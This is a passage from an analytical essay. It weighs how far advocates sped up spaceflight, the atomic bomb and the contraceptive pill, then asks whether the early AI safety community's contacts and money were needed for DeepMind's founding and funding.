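The average effect of a Norwegian founder's death is a poor guide to a laboratory with rich backers and unusually ambitious aims, just as Jones and Olken's average is a poor guide to Mao. Averages from other fields are at most a starting point, to be revised after looking at the laboratory itself.

Smaller parts of the argument can be tested more directly. Habryka considered the possibility that the community attracted people who would have gone into AI anyway. If one of the community's organisations kept the scores of everyone who applied to a workshop, a researcher could test this by comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in how many later joined AI companies would probably be due to the workshop. Applicants who missed out might still have read the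 same essays, which would make the community's influence look smaller than it was. Even a large difference would only show an effect on people's careers, and the researcher would still need to find out whether the companies could have hired someone equally good.

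## Spaceflight, the atomic bomb and the contraceptive pill

Historians usually have one case and nothing to compare it with, but they can still break it into steps. They list the events that led to a technology, find out who caused each one, and ask what else would have caused it and how soon.

Political scientists call the factual half of this work process tracing, and one of them, Stephen Van Evera, named some useful tests for the evidence at each step. Suppose the claim is that a letter persuaded a president to build a bomb. The president must then have seen the letter before he gave the order. Van Evera calls this a hoop test, because failing it rules out the claim, while passing it proves little. A note in which the president tells an aide to start building because of the letter would be a "smoking gun", since it would be very surprising if the claim were false.

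The counterfactual half is harder, partly because a delay at one step does not always delay the result. If a project needs both a budget and a design, and the design will not be ready until 1941, getting the budget in 1940 instead of 1939 does not delay the project. A short delay can also become a long one if a war ends or a friendly government leaves office in the meantime.

In each of the three cases below, a small group is said to have supplied something that nobody else would have: a vision of space travel for spaceflight, a warning about Germany for the atomic bomb, and money for the contraceptive pill.

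### Spaceflight: the enthusiasts and the army

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976) that early space technology owed more to a social movement than to ordinary commercial, military or scientific motives. He restates the history in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002). Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in America and Hermann Oberth in Germany first developed the ideas. Small volunteer groups then formed around those ideas in Germany, America, Russia and Britain. Two talented organisers, Wernher von Braun and Sergei Korolev, took the movement on what Bainbridge calls a "military detour" by winning the support of the German and Russian governments. The movement then became the official space programmes.

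On this account, the enthusiasts got their spacecraft from money that generals spent on weapons. Bainbridge traced the movement's beginnings to "non-economic, impractical, personal, and primitive desires" rather than to ordinary interests (Bainbridge 1976, quoted in Michaud 1986, ch. 14).

Bainbridge himself describes the three spaceflight pioneers as having done roughly the same thing for similar reasons, without directly influencing each other. Siddiqi (2004) notes that historians have traditionally told their stories as parallel but independent. If that is right, the theory of spaceflight was invented independently more than once, and the movement could have done without any one of its three founders.

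It is less clear who could have replaced the volunteers. The first important club was the German Society for Space Travel, founded in 1927. Von Braun was an early member, inspired partly by a novel about Mars, according to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*. In 1930 some members opened a test site in Berlin. According to Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?*, they carried out 87 launches and 270 engine tests in their first year and paid for them with donations from spectators. In the spring of 1932 three army officers in plain clothes came to watch, including Karl Becker, who was in charge of ballistics and ammunition, and Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's work on powder rockets. By the end of the year the army had arranged for von Braun, aged 20, to write a secret dissertation on liquid-fuel rockets at the University of Berlin.

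The best-known opposing account comes from Michael Neufeld, a historian at the National Air and Space Museum in Washington, who argues that the army had its own reasons for wanting rockets. A review on Penguin Random House's page for Neufeld's 1995 book, *The Rocket and the Reich*, attributes the army's interest to Becker, who believed that a radical new weapon could deal an enemy a psychological blow. An unsigned essay on the website Weapons and Warfare adds that Becker, an artillery expert, thought rockets would overcome the limits of guns, and that the programme would hardly have started without him. The enthusiasts had little influence over the army after Hitler took power, when, according to the same essay, Becker and his officers used the new police state to suppress the amateur groups and keep the work secret.

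Neufeld rejects the idea that the Treaty of Versailles explains the army's interest in rockets. Dornberger (1963), in *The German V-2*, recalled that the Germans wanted a weapon that the treaty did not forbid. In the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld calls this an entrenched myth and says the treaty's omission of rockets was unimportant. His account makes the army's interest look less like an accident of diplomacy, and so more likely to have arisen without the clubs.

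If the army had tried to build large rockets without the spaceflight enthusiasts, its closest substitute would have been Heylandt, an industrial firm it also hired around 1932 to make a small liquid-fuel engine. But Heylandt owed much of its skill with rocket engines to one of those enthusiasts, Max Valier, a writer who promoted space travel and died in an engine test in 1930. The engineer John Lienhard goes further and credits the German rockets to Oberth's science and Valier's fiction rather than to any military vision, but this leaves out the cost. A club funded by donations could not have built the V-2, a 14-metre missile that carried a one-tonne warhead.

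Other countries offer a rough comparison. In America, Goddard had private money but little interest from the armed forces, and his rockets stayed small. Britain's forces fired large numbers of solid-fuel rockets during the war without needing the country's space enthusiasts. Soviet enthusiasts got military money in 1933, but Stalin's purges wrecked their institute a few years later. Before 1945, only Germany had both committed enthusiasts and a generous army for long enough, and it was the only one of the four to build a large liquid-fuel rocket. Four countries are too few to prove that both were necessary, but the evidence fits that explanation better than the idea that either one alone was enough.

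Historians also have to be careful with the participants' later accounts. In a chapter of a NASA volume edited by Dick (2008), Neufeld describes how von Braun, Dornberger and Willy Ley, a former member of the German society who had fled the Nazis, gave the West much of its picture of the rocket programme. It suited them to say that enthusiasts had used the army to pursue spaceflight. Ley and von Braun wanted to sell the public on spaceflight, and von Braun and Dornberger had good reason not to mention the underground factory where concentration-camp prisoners built the V-2. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths to the programme, twice the number of people killed by the missile's strikes.

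Von Braun nevertheless wanted to build spaceships. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him, apparently because he and others had said at a party that Germany would probably lose the war and that their "main task" was to build a spaceship. The remark is good evidence of what he wanted, since he had nothing to gain by making it then. But it hardly shows that his wishes changed what he built, because the V-2 was still the weapon the army had asked for.

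His salesmanship may have mattered more. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, describes how von Braun and Dornberger showed Hitler a film of the first successful launch in July 1943, with von Braun narrating. Hitler was enthralled, but he had already approved production the previous year, so the meeting can at most have raised the programme's priority.

### From missiles to satellites

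Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward both the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. This is the expected delay if the German army's whole programme had not existed, which is a larger change than removing only the spaceflight enthusiasts. If the army had a 50% chance of building a similar rocket on time without the enthusiasts, their expected contribution would be half that delay, or at most five years.

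Even that head start might not have mattered for long, because nuclear weapons gave every major power a strong reason to build long-range missiles after 1945. A V-2 cost too much to be worth using to deliver a one-tonne conventional bomb, but a nuclear warhead could justify a much more expensive rocket. The essay on Weapons and Warfare argues that the early space race would have been impossible without this military spending. A missile that can carry a heavy warhead across an ocean can put something lighter into orbit with fairly small changes. The Soviet R-7 missile first flew its full range in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, six weeks later. The American armed forces wanted to use satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, and had commissioned a study of the idea as early as 1946.

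Korolev had been lobbying for a satellite since 1954, and he probably hastened Sputnik. But the Americans announced plans for a scientific satellite in 1955, and the navy's Vanguard rocket put one into orbit in March 1958, less than six months after Sputnik. This short lag suggests that Korolev's enthusiasm made little difference to the date once the missiles existed. It does not measure how long the world would have waited without a space movement, because Vanguard's engineers had gained experience by launching captured V-2s.

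In his reassessment, Bainbridge acknowledges that historians such as Neufeld and Walter McDougall have put more weight on the German war machine and on the Soviet state's faith in technology. He replies that they describe later phases and that the movement was crucial at the beginning, though he allows that how long its influence lasted is debatable. His reply is convincing for the 1920s, when no army was paying for rockets, but less so from 1932, when Becker was already looking for a weapon and the amateurs were still launching small rockets for spectators.

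Bainbridge's better argument is that ordinary interests may be enough to explain satellites but not journeys to other worlds. Nobody has travelled beyond a low orbit around the Earth since 1972, and governments and companies have mostly bought satellites for communication, weather forecasting, navigation and spying. He doubts that ordinary interests will ever lead them to pay for much more. In American surveys, the share of people who wanted more spending on space rose only from 7.8 per cent in 1973 to 10.8 per cent in 1998.

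The Moon landings are the obvious test, and they also had an ordinary motive, rivalry between governments. The historian J. R. McNeill, in the volume edited by Dick, argues that the two superpowers would not have found the money without the Cold War or something like it. Barry (1996), in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy 1953-1970*, concludes that a handful of party leaders controlled the Soviet programme for political ends, although he gives Korolev a central part in establishing it. After the Moon landings ended, Americans founded many new groups to campaign for space travel, and Bainbridge accepts Michaud's finding that they achieved no significant breakthroughs. Enthusiasts achieved very little without a government that wanted to beat a rival.

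Bainbridge ends his essay by proposing a new movement, which would record human personalities on computers and eventually send them to the stars, so he is not a detached judge of what movements can do.

### The atomic bomb: the letter that may not have mattered

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that if a neutron could make an atom release two or more neutrons, the process would spread from atom to atom and give off enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British authorities, who agreed to keep it secret. He did not yet know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, a process called fission, in December 1938, and Szilard saw at once that this might be the reaction he was looking for.

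Szilard is an attractive model for people who worry about AI because he foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and tried to do something about it. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, therefore published a study by Katja Grace to check whether this story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions, with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them. Her conclusions give only limited support to the idea that early warnings work, which makes it less likely that she found only what her sponsor hoped for.

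Szilard first tried to keep the research secret. In early 1939 he asked physicists not to publish results relevant to chain reactions, and those in America, Britain and Denmark agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and published his measurement of the neutrons that fission releases. Grace concluded that this paper led several governments to start nuclear programmes. Germany's would be among them, so Joliot-Curie's refusal would have helped start the rivalry Szilard feared.

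Szilard then turned to the American government. He and others helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed and which was dated 2 August 1939. It warned that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might get one. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, waited for a personal meeting because he feared Roosevelt might overlook the letter. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he delivered it on 11 October. By November an Advisory Committee on Uranium was recommending that the government buy uranium oxide and pay for more experiments. The committee's first grant was about $6,000.

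Many accounts treat this as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt that the Einstein-Szilard letter was vital". The physicist Edward Teller, who had driven Szilard to Einstein's house, told the Academy of Achievement that Roosevelt "immediately issued orders and we got going." Teller had first-hand knowledge of the letter but not of what Roosevelt did with it. The letter passes the hoop test, since it came before the committee, and the committee came before the bomb. Its importance depends on whether the later steps needed it.

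The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt sped up the atomic bomb. Katja Grace recorded his reasons in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* in 2014, while she was preparing her study. The uranium committee set up in response to the letter was meant to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible, and it had no plan to build either. Wellerstein suspects that without the letter a similar committee would soon have appeared elsewhere in the government. The Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into uranium. At the latest, he thinks, someone would have taken up the work when the engineer Vannevar Bush set up the National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the uranium committee, in June 1940. The letter therefore brought the work forward by eight months at most.

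The programme did not need those eight months, because in 1941 the Americans still saw no reason to build a bomb. They had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. The reason came from Britain, where in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Most physicists had assumed that it would take tonnes of ordinary uranium. The British government set up the MAUD committee to check the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practical and could be ready in time to affect the war. Wellerstein says that the British thought the job too hard for Britain but perhaps not very hard for America.

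The chairman of the American uranium committee received the MAUD report and did not pass it on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, came over from Britain to find out what had happened, and lobbied senior American scientists. They included Bush, who took control of the research away from the committee and sped it up. By late 1942 the government had decided to move into production, and the army took charge. The work cost $2 billion, compared with the $400 million Bush had expected, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

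Grace reached the same conclusion as Wellerstein. Szilard and Einstein did alert Roosevelt, but the committee he created does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The letter may even have slowed the work, because the committee held up the British report. If Bush had received it directly, he might have acted a few weeks or months sooner. But Wellerstein notes that the committee may also have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have gone into different war work. Neither effect is large enough to suggest that the letter changed the date of the bomb by much.

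Wellerstein admits that his view is speculative and that he interprets the evidence more strongly than most historians do, though he does not expect serious historians of physics to find it very controversial. He suggests that popular accounts favour the letter because Einstein and Szilard make a better story than a committee, especially since Szilard later opposed using the bomb.

Szilard's campaign for secrecy may have mattered more. It failed in Paris, but it got physicists used to holding back sensitive results, which Wellerstein thinks was Szilard's most important contribution. Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone, although the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons that his efforts may have made little difference.

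### The German bomb that was never close

The Germans fell very far behind. Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that their programme never came remotely close to a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger".

Szilard still had good reason to worry in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and it had just taken over the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. It would have been reckless to assume that nothing would come of this. But he and others believed a false counterfactual, that Germany would build the bomb if the Allies did not. Had that been true, an American bomb would have changed who got it first and perhaps brought it forward by a few months. In fact, the Allied programme brought the bomb forward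 by far more than the people who started it supposed.

It is hard to estimate how much longer a bomb would have taken without the American project. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the Americans, but it copied an American design that its spies had obtained. Soviet leaders also knew that the weapon worked, because it had destroyed two Japanese cities. Without the American project, a second country would have had neither the design nor the proof. It might have taken ten years instead of four, but that figure is very uncertain.

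Fear of a German bomb also motivated people Szilard had never met. Frisch and Peierls had the same grounds for it as he did, since one had left Germany and the other could not safely go back. Szilard was therefore easy to replace as a messenger, because his was one warning among several, but the fear itself looks very important. Without the belief that Germany might build a bomb first, the British would have had much less reason to do the work behind the report that persuaded Bush.

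The project also outlasted the belief that Germany might build a bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory because his reason for joining no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have left on those grounds. By then the project had its own factories, budget and momentum, and the war with Japan was still going on. People who start a project out of fear of a rival, as some of OpenAI's founders did, may be unable to stop it if the fear turns out to be mistaken.

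### The contraceptive pill: two million dollars

The case that advocates made a difference is much stronger for the contraceptive pill, because drug companies and governments had the chance to fund it and declined.

Margaret Sanger opened the first birth control clinic in the United States in 1916 and had long wanted a contraceptive that women could swallow. Around the beginning of 1951 she met Gregory Pincus, a biologist who ran a small private research institute in Worcester, Massachusetts. He thought hormones might prevent pregnancy by stopping the ovaries from releasing eggs. Planned Parenthood, the organisation that had grown out of Sanger's work, gave him a small grant. That autumn the drug company G. D. Searle refused his request for money, but it kept him on as a consultant and continued to send him compounds to test.

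The money came from Katharine McCormick, a biology graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose husband had inherited part of a fortune made from harvesting machines. He died in 1947, and in 1950 she wrote to Sanger to ask how she could best help birth control. In June 1953 Sanger took her to meet Pincus. Histories of the pill usually give the sums below, though accounts differ somewhat on the early ones.

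| Date | Who paid or decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Planned Parenthood | Grant to Pincus of about $3,000 a year |
| October 1951 | Searle | Refused to fund research on a contraceptive |
| June 1953 | McCormick | First cheque, usually put at $40,000 |
| Later 1950s onwards | McCormick | About $150,000 to $180,000 a year |
| 1956 | McCormick's money, Searle's pills | Large trials began in Puerto Rico |
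| 1957 | US drug regulator | Approved Searle's Enovid for menstrual disorders |
| 1960 | US drug regulator | Approved Enovid as a contraceptive |

McCormick gave around $2 million in total, roughly a thousandth of what the American government spent on the atomic bomb. She usually gave Pincus about fifty times as much each year as Planned Parenthood had. She also followed the work closely and pressed him to go faster.

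The idea did not depend on any of these people. In the 1920s an Austrian physiologist, Ludwig Haberlandt, had made animals temporarily infertile with hormones and proposed doing the same for women. American researchers showed in 1937 that the hormone progesterone stopped rabbits from releasing eggs, and Pincus's colleague Min Chueh Chang began by repeating their experiment. The idea was not enough on its own, since women did not have the pill until 1960.

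They had to wait partly for chemists, and the opposing account is strong here. Natural progesterone was expensive and worked badly when swallowed. In the 1940s Russell Marker, an American chemist, found a cheap way to make it from Mexican yams. In October 1951 Carl Djerassi and his colleagues at Syntex, a small company in Mexico City, made a version that worked well by mouth, and Frank Colton at Searle made a very similar one soon afterwards. These chemists wanted to treat menstrual disorders and other gynaecological problems, and they worked without Sanger or McCormick. Djerassi spent much of his later life arguing that popular histories gave chemists too little credit for the pill.

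One could even argue that the pill would have arrived by accident. Syntex's compound went on sale in 1957 as Norlutin, a treatment for menstrual disorders that Parke-Davis made under licence. Drugs of this kind prevent ovulation even when they are sold for another purpose. Searle's Enovid carried a warning about this, and by 1959 hundreds of thousands of American women were taking it, many of them presumably to avoid pregnancy. Without Pincus, doctors might still have noticed that Norlutin prevented ovulation and quietly prescribed it as a contraceptive.

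But this would probably have taken years, as the case of Parke-Davis shows. It was already selling an effective drug but declined to develop it as a contraceptive, apparently because it feared a Catholic boycott. Syntex had to find another partner, Ortho, which began selling the compound as a contraceptive in 1962. The two-year lag behind Enovid understates what McCormick achieved, because Ortho could see that Searle had won approval, was making money and had not suffered a serious boycott. Searle applied for approval to sell Enovid as a contraceptive only after others had paid for much of the research.

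Governments were no quicker to support contraception. Giving out contraceptives was a crime in Massachusetts, where Pincus worked, which was one reason for running the trials in Puerto Rico. President Eisenhower said in December 1959 that birth control was not the government's business, and federal funding for contraceptive research became substantial only in the later 1960s. The most plausible substitute funder was the Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller III founded in 1952 to study population growth. It had enough money, but in the early 1960s it worked mainly on intrauterine devices.

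It took Pincus seven years to get from McCormick's first cheque to an approved contraceptive. If another donor or a bolder company had started in 1957, when the new hormones went on sale, and had worked at the same pace, the pill would have arrived in 1964. If they had started in the early 1960s, it would have arrived in the late 1960s. A later group could have moved faster, because doctors would already have been using the hormones for other purposes, but it would also have faced stricter rules. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and regulators became much more cautious about safety. In the Puerto Rican trials, researchers gave women very high doses and told them little about the risks, so the trials would have had trouble meeting the later standards. A delay of about four to eight years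 seems a reasonable estimate, with a good deal of uncertainty in both directions.

Sanger was probably easier to replace than McCormick. She brought Pincus and McCormick together, but McCormick already wanted to spend her money on birth control and was an old acquaintance of Hudson Hoagland, who had founded the Worcester institute with Pincus. She might have found Pincus without Sanger. Pincus also had possible substitutes. John Rock, the Harvard gynaecologist who ran the first human trials with him, had already been giving similar hormones to infertile women in the hope that they would conceive after stopping, and he knew that the treatment suppressed ovulation. Neither man could easily have replaced McCormick, who was willing to spend $2 million on a product that respectable institutions would not support.

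### Where the substitutes were weakest

McCormick's money was the hardest part of the pill's development to replace, and she gave it because she was an advocate. People with ordinary motives had most of what else was needed but did not use it. Of the three cases, the pill is the clearest example of a movement bringing a technology forward by years.

In the case of spaceflight, Becker's army was the hardest contributor to replace, because it was willing to pay for large liquid-fuel rockets before nuclear warheads made them worthwhile. The enthusiasts come second. They trained the engineers and had few rivals in the early 1930s, but there were dozens of them and no other army was willing to pay as much. After 1945, both funders and enthusiasts became much easier to find. The movement should not get credit for the whole decade that Neufeld attributes to the V-2, since part of that credit belongs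 to the army.

Szilard's warning about the bomb was one of the easiest contributions to replace, since a navy laboratory, Bush's new committee and British scientists were all likely to raise the subject within months. The British finding that a bomb was practical was much harder to replace, because the Americans had studied the same question and leaned towards the opposite conclusion. Other physicists could have repeated the calculation, but they might have taken another year to convince anyone. A year's delay in 1941 could have postponed the bomb by five or ten years, because the war might have ended before it was ready, and Congress probably would not have spent $2 billion on an unproven weapon in peacetime. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns that the bomb's development was so complex and so subject to chance that there is "no guarantee it would turn out the same way twice."

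A contribution's fame is a poor guide to how hard it was to replace. Einstein's letter is much better known than the MAUD report or McCormick's cheques, but it probably made the least difference of the three. Advocates made the most difference when they paid for something that others could have afforded but did not want to fund, and much less when they told a government what its own scientists or allies were about to tell it anyway.

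## Whether DeepMind depended on the AI safety community

In 2010, an AGI company was about as hard to fund as a contraceptive pill had been in 1951. Most researchers thought the goal was hopeless or slightly mad, and investors saw no prospect of a product. But DeepMind's founders found a rich backer at a conference run by the Singularity Institute. The claim that the early AI safety community created DeepMind rests mainly on that meeting, but the company also needed founders who wanted to build AGI, more money in later years and eventually a buyer.

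Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Sam Altman, and an excerpt in WIRED stresses Yudkowsky's role. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) instead tells DeepMind's history through Demis Hassabis, who gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews.

### How Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis came to want AGI

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg was the closest to the community. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use this growth would become increasingly valuable, so Legg expected somebody to find them. He thought that in the 2020s people would be able to train a system on far more data than a human takes in over a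 lifetime. By 2011 he was giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, the year before Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. Legg's training also came mostly from outside the AI safety community. He worked for a New York start-up run by Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build AGI, and then took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal general-purpose learner.

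But *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025), the WIRED excerpt, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, and Legg fits that description much better than Hassabis. Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, and in 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century. However, in 2009 he criticised the institute for betting everything on one centrally coordinated and provably safe design, and said he would prefer something like a venture capital firm that backed several promising AGI teams. In 2011 he also foresaw part of the problem that critics now complain of, saying that wider awareness of the danger might do harm if large companies or governments secretly panicked and started an arms race.

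If Legg's memory is right, Kurzweil convinced him that AGI was coming, and Yudkowsky would mainly have influenced how dangerous Legg thought it was. Without Yudkowsky, Legg would probably still have tried to build AGI, perhaps with less thought about safety. This conclusion rests on what Legg remembered more than twenty years later, when he was explaining a forecast rather than listing everyone who had influenced him.

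Legg and Hassabis met around 2009 as researchers in the same neuroscience unit at University College London. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that a speech Legg gave that year "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that people might be unable to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question and giggled.

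Mallaby may mean the talk Legg gave to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October, which David Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The host was UKH+, a society of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. If Mallaby does mean this talk, a group with close ties to the AI safety community gave Legg an audience. But it is hard to believe that DeepMind needed that audience, because two colleagues in a small research unit who both hoped to build a general intelligence would very likely have discovered their shared goal over lunch.

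### Peter Thiel's two million dollars

Thiel was one of the Singularity Institute's main donors and had helped it start its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described how Hassabis approached Thiel, a strong chess player, with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

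Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, bought half of DeepMind for $2 million. Mallaby called the price derisory, but said that Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in a company whose first product was more than a decade away.

The decision also depended on Luke Nosek, another partner at Founders Fund and an early member of the PayPal team. He had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. According to Mallaby's interview with Ferriss, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and he and the other partners disliked the idea of investing in a London company. Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings and kept pressing until they agreed. At most venture firms, a few doubtful partners could have stopped the deal, but Thiel opposed making investments by vote because he thought voting would fill the portfolio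 with companies nobody objected to.

Mallaby portrays Nosek as someone who falls in love with ambitious founders, and gives no sign that worry about AI drove him. The community's contribution was therefore to bring Hassabis and Thiel to the same conference and perhaps to make Thiel take AGI seriously.

Hassabis may have been able to fund DeepMind without the AI safety community. According to a passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out, a financier named David Gammon was the closest Hassabis had come to landing a real investor. Gammon saw something deeply religious in AGI and compared building it to finding "God's algorithm". His interest is evidence that someone with no connection to the Singularity Institute could be tempted to fund AGI, though "closest" implies that Hassabis did not yet have his money. Hassabis had also raised money before, for a computer games company called Elixir.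 When a demonstration of its game crashed at the industry's biggest show, he told such a good story that it got funded anyway.

Goertzel's experience suggests that very little money was nevertheless available from the usual sources. He had wanted to build AGI since before DeepMind existed and was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, but around 2010 his project was running on small sums from commercial contracts. His connections at the institute were not enough to change that. Hassabis's talent for persuasion was probably as hard to replace as the meeting.

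Money for AI became much easier to find within about three years. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs, by a wide margin, and Google bought their tiny company the following year. Another AGI start-up, Vicarious, raised $15 million in 2012. According to the LessWrong post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, the money came from Founders Fund, which had also backed DeepMind, and Good Ventures, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Vicarious is therefore weak evidence that outsiders would pay for AGI. Google's purchase is better evidence, because Google wanted Hinton's methods for its own products.

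If Hassabis had failed to get Thiel's money in 2010, he would probably have had to wait two or three years for another large backer. He and Legg might have spent those years at a university. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university and founded a company only because that wasn't possible. But by 2013, Google could simply have hired them both. There is a fair chance that DeepMind would never have existed as a separate company, even if most of its founders' work had gone ahead elsewhere.

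### Where Hagey and Mallaby disagree

Hagey and Mallaby both treat Thiel as the crucial early investor and say Hassabis reached him through the world around the Singularity Institute, but they credit different people. In Hagey's account, Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel and strongly influenced Thiel's early AI investments. In the version Mallaby tells at public events, Hassabis won Thiel over with chess and Nosek won over the partners. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

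These accounts can both be true, since Yudkowsky could have brought the men together and left Hassabis to do the persuading. But the writers also relied on different memories. Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis and interviewed Thiel, Legg and Suleyman. Hassabis now runs Google's AI research and has a Nobel Prize, so a story about boyhood ambition and chess may suit him better than one in which a blogger helped him. Mallaby's interviews with people who have fallen out with Hassabis are some protection against this, although people who fell out with him later may not know what happened at a party in 2010.

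Hagey interviewed more than 250 people for her book, including Altman, and tells DeepMind's story from the Californian side. Her account agrees with Altman's 2023 post, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman is a long-standing friend of Thiel's and may have heard the story from the same people who told Hagey. An email from the summer of 2010 showing who asked for the meeting would be stronger evidence than either account.

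The introduction itself may not matter much. Hassabis and Legg spoke at a conference that Thiel had helped found, so they could have approached him themselves if Yudkowsky had been ill that weekend. Hagey's broader claim, that Yudkowsky influenced what Thiel was willing to invest in, is more important. If Yudkowsky had taken up another career in 2000, there might have been no Singularity Summit, and Thiel might have had no more interest in AGI than other investors did. Hassabis would then have been pitching to a stranger, if he had reached Thiel at all, and might never have met Nosek.

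### Tallinn, Musk and the sale to Google

Jaan Tallinn's investment is the clearest case of the AI safety community putting its own money into DeepMind. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky in 2009, and he also advised the company. Histories of DeepMind rarely say how much he invested. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, bought a stake as well, so by then DeepMind could raise money from people with no known connection to the community. DeepMind could probably have replaced Tallinn's money more easily than his warnings to the founders.

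Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded both of them. Musk said his rockets were the most important project in the world because people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

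In this story, the person who alarmed Musk was building the technology himself. The story supports the general worry that warnings attract people to AGI, but it does not involve Yudkowsky or Bostrom. It also comes from the company Musk later fell out with. Isaacson writes that Musk invested to keep an eye on DeepMind, which is less flattering to Hassabis than the idea that he dazzled Musk.

Founders Fund was losing enthusiasm by this time. As the sums grew, its partners asked what DeepMind's product was. This exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would transform every product. According to the *Book review*, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Nosek kept promising support, but the firm withdrew at the last minute from leading the third investment round and contributed a smaller share.

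Hassabis was tired of raising money for DeepMind, and he had several potential buyers. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was the son of an academic who had worked on early AI, and may also have become interested because Musk bragged to him about his stake in DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg by praising augmented reality and 3D printing, and decided against him when he seemed equally excited about everything. Musk also tried to buy the company, but he could not supply enough computers.

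Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or $658 million. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google then spent nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research for the next decade. One of the worst cases in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* had been that the investment in Vicarious would set off a wave of AGI projects worth $450 million over ten years. DeepMind alone was soon spending about twice that total every year.

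Google, Facebook and Musk were all bidding for DeepMind, so the sale did not need help from people worried about AI safety, though one such person may have drawn Page's attention to the company. Founders Fund may have made the sale more likely by holding back. DeepMind really depended on the community's contacts only from the summer of 2010 to perhaps 2012, but running out of money in those years would have ended the company.

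### Did the community supply the goal of AGI?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the community's ideas mattered as well as its money, though a defender of the community could concede only that it helped with money. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres ask why so many AI companies treat building AGI as an obvious goal when nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. They answer that the goal grew out of a family of overlapping ideologies.

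TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology that would transform human beings or replace them with something better. "Rationalism" here means the movement around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that people who promise AGI and people who warn about it belong to the same tradition. On this view, the safety community helped make AGI seem possible and important, then presented itself as the group that should build it carefully.

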